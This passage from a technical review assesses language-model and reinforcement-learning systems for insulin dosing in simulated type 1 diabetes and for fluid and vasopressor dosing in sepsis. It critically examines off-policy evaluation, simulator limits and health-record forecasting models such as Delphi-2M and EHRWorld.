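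The lead is small and might disappear in a fairer comparison. OpenAPS gained 2.8 points when it recalculated every 15 minutes instead of every 30, and it normally recalculates whenever a new sensor reading arrives, about every five minutes. Li and colleagues also had to approximate how it handles unannounced meals and adjusts to changing insulin sensitivity. The language models were given the scoring objective and could order finger-prick tests and sugar, whereas OpenAPS calculates only insulin doses. Li and colleagues report no margin of error for the difference.

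### Notes and free text

Claude got better at treating a patient when it could keep notes between days. Li and colleagues ran six patients for seven days and cleared the conversation every night. The average score for the week was 71.1 without notes and 74.4 with them. Adding a daily review, in which the model examined how the patient had responded and wrote a plan, raised the score to 78.7. Feedback on whether it had followed earlier plans added only 0.3 points.

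The daily scores suggest that the model learned about the individual patient. All the versions scored about 73 or 74 on the first day. By the seventh, the version without notes still scored 74, while the version with notes and a daily plan scored 86. No patient had low glucose in any version, so the improvement did not come with more hypoglycaemia. Keeping notes is an informal version of the Bayesian dose adjustment used for vancomycin. But each version had only one run per patient, and the experiment included no conventional controller that adjusted its own settings over the week.

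The agent improved even more when it had information about what was happening in the patient's life. Li and colleagues varied the information in two scenarios and kept the hourly decisions.

| Information available | Leaking infusion site | Mixed exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and device records | 55.2 | 82.1 |
| Also the time and carbohydrate of each meal | 60.1 | 96.3 |
| Also free-text reports | 98.4 | 97.9 |

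In the exercise scenario, nearly all the gain came from the meal reports, which existing pumps already accept as numbers. Free text mattered in the leak scenario, where it added 38 points. A conventional controller cannot use a sentence about a damp dressing or a changed dinner plan unless someone has written a rule for it. But if the text described the leak itself, a simple troubleshooting guide might have done nearly as well, since the remedy is always a new infusion set. By comparison, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added only 10.5 and 3.7 points when the agent had just readings and records.

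### A fast controller underneath

Running a language model every 15 minutes used about four times as much input text as running it hourly. An ordinary controller can recalculate every five minutes with very little computation, so Li and colleagues tried combining the two. The controller, built on OpenAPS, adjusted the basal rate with each glucose reading, while Claude kept its usual schedule and chose boluses, sugar and device repairs.

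| Score | Slow meals, woman of 39 | Stress, boy of 15 | After illness, boy of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast controller alone | 71.8 | 79.1 | 67.7 |
| Claude alone | 80.6 | 80.2 | 74.7 |
| Both | 85.2 | 82.8 | 74.5 |

The combination beat the fast controller in all three cases and beat Claude alone in two. Claude alone outscored the fast controller, which makes it less likely that OpenAPS lost the main test only because it ran too slowly. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each case was run only once and the fast controller was a layer for adjusting basal insulin.

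This division of work is sensible because the two jobs run at different speeds. Insulin doses need small corrections every few minutes to account for meals and changes in insulin sensitivity, and a formula does this well. Recognizing that a patient exercises every morning, or that a sensor has become inaccurate, takes several days of evidence and can wait an hour. The fast controller would also keep working if it lost its connection to the language model, which would help a developer meet the FDA's requirement for safe treatment during an interruption.

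In this design, however, a temporary basal rate from the language model takes priority over the fast controller until it expires or the model cancels it. A bad decision by the model can therefore override the part of the system that reacts fastest. A more cautious design would let the language model report a likely meal or raise the glucose target, within limits, and leave the fast controller to decide how much insulin to deliver.

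### A biased sensor and a recurring leak

Two of the 212 tasks show where this kind of supervision helps and where it fails. In the first, a nine-year-old girl misses breakfast after receiving insulin for it, then exercises, while her sensor reads too high. On the first morning, Claude checked the sensor against a meter. The sensor showed about 94 mg/dL, which looks normal, but the meter showed 50, and Claude gave her 12 g of fast-acting carbohydrate. On the second morning, it recalled the error, checked again and found 51 when the sensor showed 91. On the third, it reduced her basal insulin to 20% for two hours before the expected fall in glucose.

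Claude scored 72.8 on this task and OpenAPS 48.5. Over the three days, the girl's glucose was below 70 mg/dL for two and a half hours with Claude and almost eight hours with OpenAPS. OpenAPS had only the sensor's readings, and a reading of 94 does not indicate a need for sugar. Claude did better because it could request a second measurement and keep track of what it had found. A fixed rule requiring a meter check every morning would have revealed the same error, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

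In the second task, a teenage girl's infusion site leaks, so that at times only 15% of the insulin reaches her, and her sensor intermittently reads too high. Claude noticed the sensor error but repeatedly blamed the weak response to insulin on unreported food or changing needs. It replaced the infusion set about 13 hours after the leak began, and delivery returned to normal. The leak returned on the second and third days, but Claude did not replace the set again. It kept giving insulin, 59 boluses in all, including one of 2.5 units when the sensor had reached its upper limit. At 15% delivery, less than 0.4 units of that bolus would reach her.

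Under Claude, the girl's glucose was in range for only 10.7% of the three days, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS. Claude scored 47.4 and OpenAPS scored 66.2. Nearly three-quarters of Claude's score came from the full 35 points it received because she never had low glucose. The score is too high in one respect, because a real teenager who received so little insulin for so long could develop ketoacidosis, and the formula doesn't account for that.

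Claude had already found and fixed the fault once, so missing medical knowledge doesn't explain why it didn't return to that diagnosis when the same signs came back. The models in the intensive care experiments held on to an old interpretation for too long, while Claude dropped a correct one, but in both cases the models failed to check their current explanation against the accumulating evidence. Li and colleagues suggest explicit estimates of uncertainty and targeted measurements. A simpler safeguard would be a rule to replace the infusion set whenever several correction boluses in a row have too little effect.

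### A language model that copies another controller

Sarkar's system, LLM-T1D, uses much smaller models trained for the task. Sarkar first trained a conventional reinforcement-learning controller on simulated patients. The controller's reward falls as glucose moves away from the safe range, and it loses 15,000 points if glucose drops to 39 mg/dL or below. Sarkar then recorded the controller's doses in many situations and converted each situation into text, including the current glucose, the trend and the insulin on board. She used ordinary next-token training to tune two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion weights, to predict the text containing the controller's dose. The tuned model proposes a dose and an explanation, and the two rules described earlier check the dose before the pump acts on it.

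Sarkar tested the models on ten adults and ten adolescents from the UVA/Padova simulator. The comparison included a conventional basal-bolus treatment in which the patient announced meals but miscounted the carbohydrate, while the other controllers received no meal announcements. Glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL counted as a failure.

| | Adults in range | Adult failures | Adolescents in range | Adolescent failures |
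|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal-bolus, meals announced | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Language model (Llama) | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

The 73.5% in adults is time between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It is unrelated to the 73.5 in the DiabAgent test, which is a composite score for a narrower range. The language model kept adults in range almost four percentage points longer than the basal-bolus treatment did, without any meal announcements. But dangerous failures in adults were between four and five times as common with the language model, and in adolescents it was worse on both measures. If the failure rate is a share of simulated days, an adult on the language model would have about six such days a year, compared with one on the basal-bolus treatment. A patient would not accept the additional failures for an extra hour in range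 each day.

Sarkar attributes the improvement over the reinforcement-learning controller to a smoothing effect, arguing that a language model filters out extreme values because it writes doses as text. A simpler explanation is that the safety rules block large doses when glucose is falling, and the paper does not test the language model without them. A note on the results describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites earlier work, so it is unclear whether all the controllers were tested on the same simulated days.

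The explanations are the main reason for using a language model here, since a pump could run the original controller directly. Human evaluators of 100 scenarios found more than 90% of the explanations consistent with the data and with good teaching practice. The explanations may well help patients learn about their condition. But the original controller supplied only doses, so a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the controller arrived at the dose. Sarkar partly accepts this limit and does not treat an explanation as evidence that a dose is safe.

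### What the simulations refute and what they leave open

These experiments show that a model trained on text can control a changing bodily process. Claude did so for days at a time, with no reports of meals, and adapted to the individual without changing its weights. LLM-T1D shows that next-token training can produce a working dosing rule when the text contains suitable doses. But neither result shows that a language model can do without a model of the body. Claude received estimates of active insulin and carbohydrate from an ordinary program, and the LLM-T1D models learned from a controller trained on a simulator. The evidence supports combining the two kinds of model more strongly than it supports using a language model alone.

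Simulated patients also comply with the agent's requests. The simulated nine-year-old ate her sugar within minutes and had her finger pricked whenever the agent asked. A real child may be asleep, at school or tired of needles. Patients also forget to mention a snack or report it an hour late, and they may stop answering if the agent's questions annoy them. Free text and extra measurements produced some of the largest gains, so patients' behavior could matter as much as the model's reasoning.

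A simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of. Li and colleagues based theirs on a published model of glucose that includes exercise, and acknowledge that the gap between simulation and real physiology limits how far their results apply to patients. They also gave every task equal weight, although some of these combinations of events must be rare. The 212 tasks cover 636 simulated days, whereas patients in the 2019 trial used the controller for about 20,000 days in total. A severe event that happens once in several thousand days would probably never appear in the simulated days, however the doses were chosen.

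Sarkar proposes starting with old sensor and pump records and then running the controller in shadow mode, where it calculates doses that nobody delivers. Shadow mode would expose absurd doses, but it can't show how glucose would have responded to a different dose, so researchers also need to test the controller in patients. A trial the size of the Vivera study could compare a fast controller alone with the same controller supervised by a language model, in the same people, and count how often they ignored the model's requests.

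## Choosing fluids and vasopressors in sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Blood pressure often falls, and the organs no longer receive enough blood. Doctors can run fluid into a vein or give vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. They may have to adjust both doses for days, much as patients with diabetes adjust their insulin. But researchers have no trusted simulator of septic patients, so they have mostly used old hospital records both to learn dosing rules and to evaluate them.

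### The decision and the missing simulator

*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, then adding vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. Doctors usually aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mmHg. The article adds that a single target does not suit every patient and that doctors still debate how to balance the two treatments. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* explains that excess fluid can collect in the lungs and that doctors may later have to remove it with diuretics. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, in which fluid alone can't maintain blood pressure, die in hospital.

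Sepsis is much harder to simulate than type 1 diabetes. A glucose simulator has to represent a few well-studied processes, and frequent sensor readings show how far its predictions are off. A sepsis simulator has to represent the infection, heart, blood vessels, lungs and kidneys. *Leashing heterogeneous sepsis with phenotype-informed decision support modeling* (Yoon and Shah, 2026) also stresses how much patients with the same diagnosis differ. Researchers can feed volunteers test meals to measure how glucose responds, but they can't give septic patients experimental doses just to fit a model.

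A simulator called ICU-Sepsis exists, but *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) notes that it is derived from MIMIC-III, the older version of the Boston database MIMIC-IV. Any false treatment effect in those records can carry over into the simulator, where a treatment rule that exploits the error will do well.

### The AI Clinician

Much later work builds on the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm used 48 variables, including vital signs and laboratory results, to assign each step to one of 750 patient states. Combining five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor gave 25 possible treatments.

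The researchers then counted how often patients in state *s* who received treatment *a* moved to each other state *s*′. These counts give the transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Survival to 90 days earned a reward of 100 and death a penalty of 100. If a delay doesn't reduce the reward, the value of a treatment is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′),

where *V*(*s*′) is the expected final reward from the next state onwards. The algorithm calculates these values for the current rule, switches each state to its highest-valued treatment, and repeats until no treatment changes. This is reinforcement learning from a fixed set of records, with no new patients.

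Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. It scored 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. It recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave and would have used vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

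A value of 100 − 200*m* corresponds to a death rate of *m*, again ignoring delay. Taken at face value, the scores imply that the AI Clinician would cut the death rate from about 22% to 8%. The researchers say that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. A gain this large from adjusting two existing treatments is a good reason to examine how the score works.

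### Scoring a rule that nobody has followed

The AI Clinician's score comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses patients treated under one rule to estimate how another would perform. The method, weighted importance sampling, is a weighted average over stays:

*V* = Σᵢ *ρ*ᵢ*G*ᵢ / Σᵢ *ρ*ᵢ, with *ρ*ᵢ = ∏ₜ *π*ₑ(*a*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ) / *π*_b(*a*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ)

*G*ᵢ is the total reward from stay *i*. At each step *t*, *π*_b is the estimated probability that doctors would give the treatment on record, and *π*ₑ is the probability that the new rule would give it. The method multiplies the ratios *π*ₑ/*π*_b over the whole stay, so a stay counts for more if its treatments are typical of the new rule but unusual for doctors.

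A fixed rule recommends exactly one treatment in each state, so *π*ₑ is 1 when the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement removes the whole stay from the average. Suppose a rule matches the doctors half the time, independently at each of the 18 four-hour steps in a 72-hour stay. The chance of a match throughout is

(1/2)¹⁸ = 1 / 262,144.

A dataset of 20,092 such stays would contain an average of 0.08 complete matches, so it would probably contain none. If the rule agreed with doctors 90% of the time, about 3,000 stays would match. The method can work for small changes to existing practice, but there is little data for evaluating a rule that often departs from it.

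Short stays are much more likely to pass this filter. If half the 20,092 stays lasted six steps and half lasted 18, about 157 of the short ones would match and almost certainly none of the long ones. The score would then describe only patients with short records. Researchers can keep more stays in the average by modifying the rule to give a small probability to each treatment it doesn't recommend, but the score then applies to the modified rule rather than the one they propose.

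Uneven weights are a problem in real data too. The effective sample size, (Σ*ρ*ᵢ)² / Σ*ρ*ᵢ², estimates how many equally weighted patients would provide the same information. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated treatment rules on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the actual sample, about one-fiftieth of the study's minimum, so the researchers ruled out importance weighting and used another method.

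### The dispute over the AI Clinician

A rule that never gives fluid or vasopressors also scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out how implausible this is and argued that the score fails to account for difficult patients. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the new rule's score if the rule would have treated that patient differently.

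*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers' reply, explains that the evaluation of the no-drug rule discards everyone who received a drug, so only the healthiest patients remain. It argues that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit in this way, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. That makes the same distortion less likely, but it doesn't show that patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were as sick as the rest. By giving this explanation, the developers also concede that the score can make a bad rule look good.

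The developers also tested the transition probabilities by simulating 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' usual treatment. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. The model can therefore reproduce the average result of existing practice, but the test doesn't show what would happen under the new rule. This limitation matters most when the rule departs from what doctors do. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, they had given it less often, so the estimated effect could rest on few patients.

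Jeter and colleagues also built their own version and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while the system recommended no treatment. This example is weak evidence against the original because it concerns a single patient, and their version used one-hour steps and a different, much smaller group of patients.

Their criticism of the four-hour steps is stronger. Vasopressors act almost at once, so if a patient's blood pressure collapses and a doctor restores it with a vasopressor, the four-hour average may look normal. The data then seem to show a doctor giving the drug to someone who did not need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. Sun and Tang later compared several step lengths and got the best overall results with one and two hours (*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning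 for Sepsis Treatment*, 2026).

The diabetes simulator allows a more direct test, because researchers can use a learned rule to treat simulated patients and compare the outcome with the rule's predicted score. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) did this and found that converting records to fixed time steps made the rules substantially worse in use, and that standard off-policy evaluation could fail to detect the decline. Sepsis researchers have no comparable way to check their scores.

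The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted some credit for keeping blood pressure up, since a system rewarded only for survival may never learn why doctors give these drugs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes worsened survival. Survival is the right goal, but it is a single result that follows many decisions, so it reveals little about any one dose. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) try to use clinicians' notes to measure more fully how well a patient did.

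### Unrecorded reasons for treatment

Confounding can also bias off-policy evaluation. The formula assumes that when doctors chose treatments for patients in the same recorded state, their choices did not depend on anything else that affects survival. That assumption fails if a doctor gives more vasopressor because a patient's skin has become mottled, or withholds fluid because a scan shows a failing heart, and the data do not record the reason.

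When a family and the medical team agree to stop intensive treatment, nurses reduce the vasopressors and the patient dies. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that learned sepsis treatment rules copied this withdrawal for patients who were still meant to receive full treatment. One rule lowered the vasopressor dose as blood lactate rose, although rising lactate is a sign that tissues may not be getting enough oxygen.

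Treatments missing from the data can also change a conclusion. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III patients to compare always giving intravenous treatment with never giving it, on a measure of organ failure where lower is better. A standard method found almost no difference, with 66.3 for always treating and 67.2 for never treating. A method that allows for treatment decisions missing from the data found a clear advantage for treatment, 62.1 against 68.6. The true values are unknown, so this doesn't prove the second method right, but it shows how much the result depends on an assumption that can't be tested from the records alone.

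In the stroke registry, standard methods showed a statistically significant improvement over doctors' treatment (*p* = 0.048). Adding an intermediate reward for avoiding early deterioration made the result look much stronger (*p* = 0.0002). Yet when the researchers compared five families of learning algorithm using a common reward, none gave evidence of improvement. In their paper, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, they attribute the apparent improvement to confounding.

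### SepsisAgent

SepsisAgent, by Wu and colleagues, combines a language model with a learned simulator. They built the simulator from 20,092 sepsis stays in MIMIC-IV and kept the four-hour steps and the five-by-five grid of doses. The simulator is a small neural network that reads a stay step by step and, given a proposed dose, predicts 42 clinical variables four hours later. A separate part estimates the risk of death within 90 days, and ranks a patient who died above one who survived about 80% of the time.

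At each step, the language model can simulate up to three treatments per request, and can make more requests before it prescribes. The simulator's accuracy figures come from patients who received the doses that doctors chose, so they are not direct evidence of how the same patients would have responded to other doses, which is what the language model uses the simulator to predict.

A published example shows how misleading the responses can be. A 76-year-old man had passed 600 mL of urine in four hours and had a platelet count of 151. The simulator returned these predictions for the next four hours, all without vasopressors:

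| Fluid dose | Urine (mL) | Platelets | Lactate (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 56 | 59 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 1,719 | 220 | 2.8 |
| Very high | 679 | 181 | 1.3 |

A change in fluid dose could hardly cause such swings in platelets, and the numbers look like random variation. SepsisAgent nevertheless used the fall in lactate as a reason to prescribe the very high dose. Its written reasoning did not mention that the man's oxygen saturation was only 91% on pure oxygen, which called for caution because extra fluid might collect in his lungs.

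### Simulator access without training

Wu and colleagues first gave three general language models access to the simulator without further training, then added a short summary of sepsis guidelines. They scored each version on 725 stays. They estimated value mainly with a doubly robust method, which fits a model of each treatment's value and then corrects its predictions with importance-weighted outcomes.

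| Model | Alone | With simulator | With simulator and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8.32 | 8.78 | 9.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.17 | 4.05 | 4.49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.13 | 7.61 | 7.31 |

The simulator helped o3 a little and halved Gemini's score. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model must learn how to use simulated responses. They count an overdose when the model prescribes a high vasopressor dose when mean arterial pressure is already above 95 mmHg. The overdose figures are consistent with the preference for quick improvements that they saw in untrained models. Simulator access made overdoses slightly more common in all three models, while adding the guidelines reduced them, in o3 from 1.72% of decisions to 0.24%.

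The gain of 0.46 for o3 may be due to chance. The final reward in this study is 15 for survival and −15 for death, and about a third of patients died. Even a plain average of 725 such rewards has a standard error of about 0.5. Comparing two versions on the same patients removes some of this noise, but importance weighting can add much more. Gemini's fall of 4.1 is harder to attribute to chance.

### Three stages of training

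SepsisAgent uses Qwen3-4B, an open language model with only 4 billion weights. The first two stages of its training mainly taught it to imitate examples. In the first stage, it learned to predict death in hospital and the need for vasopressors within 24 hours, and to recommend a suitable treatment. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations for about 100,000 of these training examples after seeing what the doctors had prescribed. The second stage used about 1,000 longer examples in which GPT-4.1 consulted the simulator several times before arriving at the doctors' choice.

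In the third stage, the model treated each simulated patient several times, and the algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored higher than the others. Besides the reward for survival, the model gained points for improvements in organ function and lactate, and lost 10 points for breaking a guideline.

| | Doubly robust value | Weighted importance sampling | Followed guidelines | Unsafe doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
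| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 94.8% | 0.54% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.79 | 7.34 | 78.0% | 2.75% |
| After stage 1 | 9.21 | 7.17 | 88.0% | 1.09% |
| After stage 2 | 8.99 | 6.81 | 96.9% | 0.51% |
| After stage 3 (SepsisAgent) | 10.01 | 11.14 | 98.0% | 0.22% |

Training clearly changed the doses. The fall in unsafe doses is the most convincing result, because Wu and colleagues took their definitions of unsafe from an earlier safety analysis of the AI Clinician and did not use them as a reward. Doctors validated a sample of 241 stays and found overdosing in 0.8% with SepsisAgent, compared with 7.1% to 10.3% with the three general models that used the simulator. Guideline adherence is less convincing, because the third stage of training penalised violations directly.

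The evidence that training is necessary is weaker than it looks in the table. With the simulator and the guidelines but no special training, o3 scored 9.46, followed the guidelines 96.9% of the time and gave unsafe doses 0.33% of the time. The gap between o3 and SepsisAgent on the main estimate is again about the size of the sampling error. A small trained model may still be cheaper and easier for a hospital to run.

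### Why untrained language models outscore doctors

Without a simulator or sepsis training, all seven general language models in the study scored between 5.84 and 8.63, above the doctors' 5.06. If most of the score comes from the reward of 15 for survival or −15 for death, it corresponds to a death rate of (1 − score/15) / 2. This gives 33% for the doctors, which matches the share of patients in the dataset who died. By the same formula, the death rate would be 24% for the untrained Qwen3-4B, 22% for o3 and 17% for SepsisAgent.

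These figures are hard to believe. They would mean that a small general chatbot, given a table of measurements every four hours, could prevent more than a quarter of deaths among patients already in intensive care. No known change in fluid and vasopressor dosing has come close to that effect. Language models can reproduce the guidelines, though, and some of their doses may well be better than those doctors gave.

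The same models also recommended overdoses more often than doctors gave them, in 0.41% to 2.58% of decisions compared with 0.19%. A rule could in principle save lives on average while making more of these mistakes. But the score can hardly detect them, because doctors so rarely give a high vasopressor dose to someone with high blood pressure. With few recorded outcomes to correct the fitted value model's prediction, the doubly robust estimate depends on that prediction, which can be far too high. In the stroke study, values read directly from the learned model were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation.

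The small test set makes this worse. Stays averaged nearly 12 steps. If every stay had 12 steps and a fixed rule had a 50% chance of matching the doctor at each step, the expected number of complete matches among the 725 test stays would be about 0.2.

The estimates also disagree on whether the AI Clinician outperforms doctors, and by how much. Wu and colleagues scored their own version of it on two sets of patients from the same Boston hospital, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. In MIMIC-IV, its lead over doctors was 0.92 on the doubly robust estimate and 4.67 on weighted importance sampling. In MIMIC-III, the leads were 4.01 and 0.62. On a third estimate, which applies the weights step by step, it scored below the doctors in both sets.

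Wu and colleagues define the third estimate so that each step's average includes only the stays still under way, which means the total can exceed the average reward. Suppose two patients survive, and one's record ends at the first step and the other's at the second. Their average reward is 15, but the formula gives 15/2 for the first step and 15/1 for the second, a total of 22.5. This probably explains why the doctors' own record scores 10.82 on this estimate and only 5.27 on weighted importance sampling, and how SepsisAgent can score 23.40 when survival is worth only 15.

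These results therefore provide little evidence that any of the language models would save more patients than doctors do, and they don't show that the models would do worse. SepsisAgent's better safety record and improved predictions of death and vasopressor need are a better reason to study it further, because they don't depend on off-policy evaluation.

### Tests with doctors and at the bedside

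*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system with a good off-policy score also gives good advice. The system finds the 100 most similar moments in earlier patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. On 6,928 patients, it scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (interval 1.22 to 4.61). The advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely.

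Small groups may explain part of this. If three of the 100 similar patients received an unusual treatment with a true death rate of 20%, all three would survive about half the time, and the treatment could look like the best choice.

The researchers then wrote up six complex cases and had five sepsis experts rate every treatment option. In a randomised experiment, 228 critical care physicians each chose treatments for four to six cases, with one case presented without AI. The other cases came with a single AI recommendation, a few options to consider, or a few to avoid.

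| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have, by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A system that outscored doctors overall gave advice on these six cases that was worse than the physicians' own judgement. The cases were deliberately difficult, so this doesn't contradict the overall score, but doctors are most likely to want help with cases like these.

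Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that physicians improved on the poor recommendations, often by choosing a neighbouring dose, and suggest that disagreement made them think again, as some physicians wrote. But physicians who ignored the system would also have beaten 31.8%, and the gain from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant. The experiment shows fairly well that physicians did not follow bad advice blindly, but it leaves open whether the advice improved their decisions.

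Tests of the AI Clinician in hospitals have been small. Its developers wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed its recommendations for batches of patient data in a first study, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. The next study was to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 planned patients and a start in February 2023, but it has not been updated since that month, and the study's status is unknown.

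No trial appears to have randomly assigned septic patients to care guided by a learned dosing rule and reported how many survived. If SepsisAgent could cut deaths from 33% to 17%, a trial would need a little over 200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a more believable fall, from 33% to 30%, would take about 7,500 patients.

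## Simulating a patient's future with health-record models and digital twins

Developers of insulin controllers can test a new dosing rule on simulated patients, but sepsis researchers have no simulator they trust. One way to build a simulator is to train a model on many patients' records and have it continue a new patient's record. Such a model can cover almost any disease, but it learns what happened under the treatments that doctors chose. The other main way is to write physical equations for one part of the body and fit them to one person's measurements. The resulting model usually covers only one organ or one drug, but its equations specify how a treatment acts, so it can simulate treatments the patient has never had.

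### How Delphi-2M samples a medical future

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the diseases a person will develop over years or decades. It is a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model, and its tokens are diagnoses instead of words. A person's history becomes a list of pairs of an age and a token, such as 52 and high blood pressure. Each diagnosis appears once, at the age it was first recorded. The 1,258 tokens cover 1,256 diagnoses, death and "no event". The researchers insert "no event" at random, about once every five years, so that the model can update its predictions during long healthy periods. The model also receives the person's sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking, but doesn't predict them.

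Delphi-2M predicts both which event comes next and when, whereas a language model predicts only the next token. Delphi-2M gives each possible event *i* a rate *λ*ᵢ. If the rates stay constant until something happens, the average wait for the next event is 1 / Σ*λ*, and that event is *i* with probability *λ*ᵢ / Σ*λ*.

Suppose a 60-year-old has only three possible events, with yearly rates of 0.06 for high blood pressure, 0.03 for diabetes and 0.01 for death. The rates add up to 0.10, so the average wait for the first event is 10 years, and high blood pressure has a 60% chance of coming first. The program draws a waiting time and an event at random, perhaps high blood pressure at 64. It adds this event to the person's history, calculates new rates and draws again, until the person dies or the simulation reaches a set age. Repeating the process gives many possible futures for the same person.

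Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers, and kept another 100,639 for validation. They then applied it unchanged to 1.93 million people in Danish registries. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a person who gets a disease than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. They compared people of the same sex and similar age, because age alone predicts many diseases.

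| Test | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| UK validation group, next diagnosis | 0.76 |
| UK validation group, ten years ahead | 0.70 |
| UK participants, a later year | 0.69 |
| Danish registries | 0.67 |

The small drop in Denmark is impressive, since the Danish data didn't include weight, smoking or drinking. Delphi-2M also did about as well as standard risk scores for heart disease and dementia. For diabetes it did worse than a single HbA1c measurement, which the model doesn't take as input.

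Delphi-2M is better at predicting what will happen to a population than to one person. Researchers used it to simulate the health of about 63,600 people from age 60, and the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. But only 17% of the diagnoses simulated for the first year were correct, falling to under 14% after twenty years, compared with 12–13% when using age and sex alone. A health service could use such a model to plan how many dialysis places it will need, but a single simulated future is a poor guide to what will happen to that person.

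The model learned some patterns that come from the records and not from the diseases. It predicts septicaemia, a severe infection of the blood, at eight times the rate in people with any other hospital record as in people without one. This is partly because people who go to hospital are often sicker, but the model also learned from gaps in the UK Biobank, which lacks hospital data for some participants and periods. This problem is common in health records. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 272 laboratory tests at two hospitals, which found that for 86% of the tests, whether the test had been ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result.

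Delphi-2M has no tokens for treatments, so it cannot predict the effect of a statin. Changing a smoker's input to "never smoked" would not show the effect of quitting either, because people who never smoked differ from smokers in many other ways. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the model's associations as causes that could be used to change someone's future health.

### EHRWorld adds treatments

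In *EHRWorld*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of hospital stays that includes treatments. They fine-tuned open language models with 4 to 14 billion weights on most of 110,513 admissions from MIMIC-IV. Their system divides events into inquiries, such as blood tests, and interventions, such as drugs. It predicts a result for each inquiry. An intervention produces no immediate result, but it is added to the history used for all later predictions.

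In the main test, the model started at admission and generated every result until discharge, using its own earlier predictions as the history. The table compares the largest version with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had no special training for the task.

| | EHRWorld | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers within 25%, with the true history | 80.6% | 78.9% |
| Numbers within 25%, with its own predictions as history | 71.6% | 67.4% |
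| Normal or abnormal status, with its own predictions (F1) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Non-numerical results, with its own predictions (F1) | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Mu and colleagues conclude that language models with only medical knowledge struggle to keep a patient's state consistent, and that training on patient trajectories matters more than model size. Their data support the second point fairly well. A general model with 235 billion weights was almost no better at predicting numerical results than one from the same family with 30 billion. But GPT-5.2 was only about four points behind EHRWorld on the long numerical forecasts. More than four-fifths of EHRWorld's lead in the overall score came from non-numerical results, such as bacterial cultures, and some of that lead may come from learning how this hospital words its reports.

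The test is also easier than a real forecast. The input includes diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. Fan and colleagues cite work showing that this kind of error substantially inflates measured accuracy and that a model trained this way does worse when given only what was known at the time. Mu and colleagues also removed the stays with the most events, which probably excluded many of the sickest patients.

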